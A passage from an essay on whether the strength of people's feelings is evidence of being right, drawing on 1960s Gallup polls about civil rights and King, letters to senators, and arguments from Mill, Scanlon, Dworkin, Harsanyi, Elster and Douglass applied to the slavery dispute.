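| May 1961 | Whether sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other protests would help or hurt integration | 28% | 57% |
| August 1963 | The planned March on Washington | 23% | 60% |
| May 1964 | Whether mass demonstrations would help or hurt racial equality | 16% | 74% |
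| May 1965 | Siding with civil rights groups or with Alabama over Selma | 48% | 21% |
| August 1966 | Opinion of King | 33% | 63% |

Pollsters asked about the Freedom Riders only among the 67% of people who could say something about who the Riders were, and about the march only among the 71% who had heard of it. Two of the questions were about whether protests worked, and someone could think protests were counterproductive and still want integration. Many people evidently did, because Gallup found 58% and 59% approval for the new Civil Rights Act in two polls in autumn 1964.

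Strength of feeling would have been no better a guide than these percentages. Gallup asked people to rate King from −5 to +5, and according to CNN, 39% gave him −5 in 1966. Those ratings alone subtract 195 points for every 100 Americans. If all of King's supporters had given him +5, they would have added only 165. Adding up strength of feeling would therefore have gone against him, as a headcount did. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Whether King's Dream Has Been Realized* (2011) attributes some of this hostility to his opposition to the Vietnam War.

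In May 1963, 92% of Black Americans had a favourable opinion of King, compared with 35% of white Americans. That April, 72% of Black respondents said they would join a peaceful march for equal rights in their area. They made up only 11% of the sample, so near-unanimous support among the people with the most at stake did little to change the national figures.

Segregationists were committed too. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, white southerners formed Citizens' Councils to resist. Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Jul 11, 1954* reports that the councils had 60,000 members within a year and 250,000 by 1957. The American Anti-Slavery Society had also claimed 250,000 members in 1838, when the country had about a tenth as many people. According to the King Institute's *White Citizens' Councils (WCC)*, the councils used economic pressure, intimidation and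 violence. In 1966 they and another group petitioned the federal government to investigate whether King and more than 100,000 other activists had Communist connections.

Opponents of the Civil Rights Act also wrote many letters. *Mail to Senators Favors Rights Bill*, a news report by Bevard published before the act passed, quotes a Presbyterian body's estimate that letters to the Senate were running between 10 and 20 to 1 against it. At 10 to 1, opponents sent 91% of the letters. The autumn polls suggest they were at most about 42% of the public, which gives an amplification ratio of at least 2.2.

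That estimate may have been too gloomy, since an aide to Senator Hubert Humphrey told Bevard that groups supporting the bill tended to be pessimistic about the mail. Letters to Humphrey from his own state were about four to one in favour, as were letters to Senator Leverett Saltonstall from Massachusetts, but 99% of Saltonstall's letters from other states opposed the bill. The aide said the totals depended on which side was organising that week.

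Most Americans had an unfavourable opinion of King in 1966, but by 2011, 94% had a favourable one. The later majority does not prove that he was right, any more than the earlier one proved him wrong, because the case for ending segregation was just as good in both years.

### What strong feeling can reveal

Strong feeling can still be useful evidence of how much a person will gain or lose. Outsiders often don't know how badly a policy hurts someone, and a person who gives up a week's wages to protest against it has probably suffered more than someone who is indifferent to it.

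Many utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, go further. *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, quotes the economist John Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy", under which the ultimate test of what is good for a person "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If so, a decision-maker who wants to do the most good has to consider how strongly people want things.

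Harsanyi's principle concerns what is good for the person who has the preference, and it does not make that person a reliable judge of right and wrong. A slaveholder's fury at the abolitionists may be excellent evidence that emancipation would make him miserable, but it is hardly evidence that owning people is morally permissible. Philosophers have identified several problems with using strong feeling even as evidence of how much a person has at stake.

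### Mill on taking offence

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) complained that people treat their feelings about how others should behave as a substitute for reasons. He wrote that an opinion about conduct unsupported by reasons "can only count as one person's preference". If the only reason offered is that other people feel the same way, the opinion is still just a preference, held by many people instead of one. On this view, a thousand angry letters without an argument show only that a thousand people dislike something.

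Mill made a different objection in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He gave the example of a religious bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings, replies that they ignore his by continuing their worship. Mill saw "no parity" between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that they hold it. He compared the two to an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. In Mill's view, people who disapprove may avoid the believer or tell him he is a fool, but they may not force him to stop.

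A utilitarian can reply that being offended is unpleasant, so leaving it out of the total is arbitrary. The offence will usually be outweighed, because someone who has to give up their religion suffers far more than a neighbour who disapproves of it. But if 10,000 people each suffer slightly from one person's worship, their combined distress could exceed the believer's. Mill, himself a utilitarian, could best reply that societies do better in the long run with a general rule that protects liberty. If offence could justify a ban, people would also have a reason to cultivate it.

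Mill was protecting conduct that mainly concerns the person who engages in it. Owning someone also concerns the person owned, so a slaveholder could not have used Mill's argument to tell Garrison that what happened on a plantation was none of his business. Abolitionists were also upset by how other people behaved, but Garrison's case rested on the injury to the enslaved and would have been just as good if slavery had never upset him. The men who attacked him for publishing a newspaper are much closer to Mill's bigot.

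### Scanlon on urgency

*Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) distinguishes how strongly a person prefers something from how *urgent* it is, which depends on an objective judgement of the interest at stake. Scanlon imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than other people want food, but Scanlon denies that this gives him an equally strong claim to help. Food and physical safety are urgent whether or not the person complains about lacking them.

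Judged by urgency, enslaved people had by far the strongest claim. They needed control of their own bodies and protection from violence and from the sale of their children. Slaveholders stood to lose wealth and status. Some may have dreaded that loss as much as anything, but avoiding it was still less urgent. A widow whose only income came from two enslaved workers did urgently need food and shelter. That was a reason for someone to support her, but it gave her no claim to other people's labour.

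Utilitarians can accept most of this by treating urgency as a practical way to estimate well-being. Officials can't observe well-being directly, and anyone can exaggerate, but hunger is relatively easy to verify. Most people also gain much more from a first meal than from a monument. The two views disagree only if the man really would be happier with his monument than a hungry person would be with food. In that case, a strict utilitarian has to help him build it, while Scanlon does not.

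An objective standard is also difficult to use, because someone has to decide which interests are urgent. Scanlon admitted that the reasons for using one seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular", and by 1982 he doubted that the idea of well-being could carry so much weight in moral theory. Wisniewski, in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, questions whether any element of well-being is completely independent of what people want. In law, Lewinsohn-Zamir criticises economic analysis for concentrating on satisfying preferences and largely ignoring objective alternatives.

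These doubts matter more for close cases than for slavery. Almost any list of urgent interests would include not being whipped.

### Dworkin on preferences about other people

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about what the person gets, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. In one of his examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if the town counts their support, each swimmer's interest in effect counts for more than a theatregoer's, simply because other people think more highly of swimmers.

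The danger is greater when the external preference comes from contempt. A white voter in 1950 might have wanted Black students kept out of a law school even if he had no plans to study law. If his preference counts, Black applicants lose partly because other people think they deserve less. Dworkin thought this undermines the main attraction of utilitarianism, that it treats everyone as an equal.

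Leaving out external preferences would remove a slaveholder's wish to see Black people kept beneath him, but not his personal interest in his wealth. It would also remove nearly everything that white abolitionists wanted, because they were mainly concerned with what happened to other people. Suppose that in the invented population, the five reformers care only about the 20 excluded people and all the opposition is personal. Dropping external preferences lowers support for reform among the original 100 people from 50 to 0, while opposition stays at 200. If the 20 can take part, their personal preferences add up to 1,000 and reform wins.

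Dworkin's rule therefore works well when everyone affected can use the channel, but otherwise it silences the only people speaking for those who can't. This would have been disastrous in the 1830s, and would be a serious problem today for campaigns on behalf of animals or future generations, who can't write in.

Utilitarians have several replies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1979 that counting a neighbour's support for the pool is not double counting, because the swimmer and the neighbour are different people and each counts once. Ignoring the neighbour would leave one person's preference uncounted. Hart's argument about counting is convincing, but it gives no reason to count contempt.

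Others would leave out many external preferences for a different reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger with a disease that seems to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's life go better. A utilitarian who wants to add up benefits could therefore ignore the preference without thinking it any less admirable. But an abolitionist might reasonably object if the utilitarian claimed to take her into account while ignoring what she cared about most.

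Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as malice, envy and sadism. His rule would count the abolitionist's sympathy and exclude the slaveholder's contempt, which seems right in this case. But someone must decide which preferences are antisocial, and slaveholders accused abolitionists of malice towards the South. An official could not settle that accusation by measuring each side's anger.

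### When people learn to want less

People can also feel less strongly than their situation warrants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described how people form *adaptive preferences* by adjusting what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty and oppression. Someone who has never had much may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for more, so a survey of preferences would underestimate how badly off they are.

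In the invented population, the 20 excluded people each want reform at strength 50. If a lifetime of hardship had reduced this to 7, their combined strength would be 140. Adding the reformers' 50 would bring the total for reform to 190, against 200 for the other side. Reform would lose because oppression had weakened the excluded people's desire for it.

The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, described how slaveholders tried to make enslaved people content. In his *Narrative* (1845) he wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". But he explained that enslaved people often told strangers they were content because they feared their masters would hear what they had said. In those cases they were hiding their real preferences, which had not adapted to slavery at all. The rebellion in Jamaica is strong evidence that many enslaved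 people wanted freedom enough to die for it.

An anonymous survey might show a decision-maker what people want if they are hiding it, but if they have stopped wanting it, no survey will help unless it also shows them what life could be like with it.

Harsanyi's reply was to count people's *true* preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully in a suitable state of mind. Utilitarians who care about happiness instead of preferences have a simpler answer, since a beating hurts whether or not the victim has come to expect it. Both approaches handle the fox reasonably well, but they let an observer overrule what people say they want.

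Defenders of slavery also claimed to know what was good for the enslaved. On 6 February 1837, the day Adams raised the petition from twenty-two people, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". A claim about someone else's true preferences is safest when that person can eventually reject it. Few people who had been free asked to become slaves, while thousands of enslaved people ran away. Those choices are much better evidence of what people wanted than Calhoun's confidence or Garrison's.

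### Feeling, stakes and argument in the slavery dispute

The table separates how strongly people felt about emancipation from what they stood to gain or lose and the arguments they could make for their position.

| Person | Strength of feeling | Personal stake | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| White abolitionist | Very strong | Usually small | Slavery does terrible harm to people who never agreed to it |
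| Slaveholder | Strong | Wealth and status | The law had let him acquire these people as property |
| Enslaved person | Often very strong, but dangerous to express | Control of body, work and family | The abolitionist's argument, with first-hand knowledge of the harm |

An abolitionist and a slaveholder might have written equally furious letters to an official. The slaveholder personally had more to lose, so an official who weighed only the letter writers' own stakes would have sided with him. But the slaveholder's argument assumed that the law should allow one person to own another, which was the point in dispute. His argument was no stronger if he had paid a high price or would be ruined by emancipation, though ruin might have been a reason to help him afterwards.

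Deborah Weston's long walks to collect signatures showed that she was sincere and thought the cause worth a great deal of effort, but they did not add to the case against slavery. A northerner who read the same pamphlets, agreed with every word and stayed at home had just as good an argument and was just as likely to be right, though he was less useful to the movement.

Enslaved people's testimony was different because it included facts that most northern readers didn't know. Even a calm description of a family's sale would have been strong evidence of what slavery did, while a furious letter with no such details would have shown only the writer's anger. Strong feeling is weak evidence of being right, but it is worth investigating because it often leads officials to someone who knows about a harm. The officials can then check whether the harm is real, how urgent it is and whether anyone has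 a good reason for allowing it.

Such an official would also need to look for people who had sent nothing, which in 1837 would have meant the enslaved people whom the House had just barred from petitioning.
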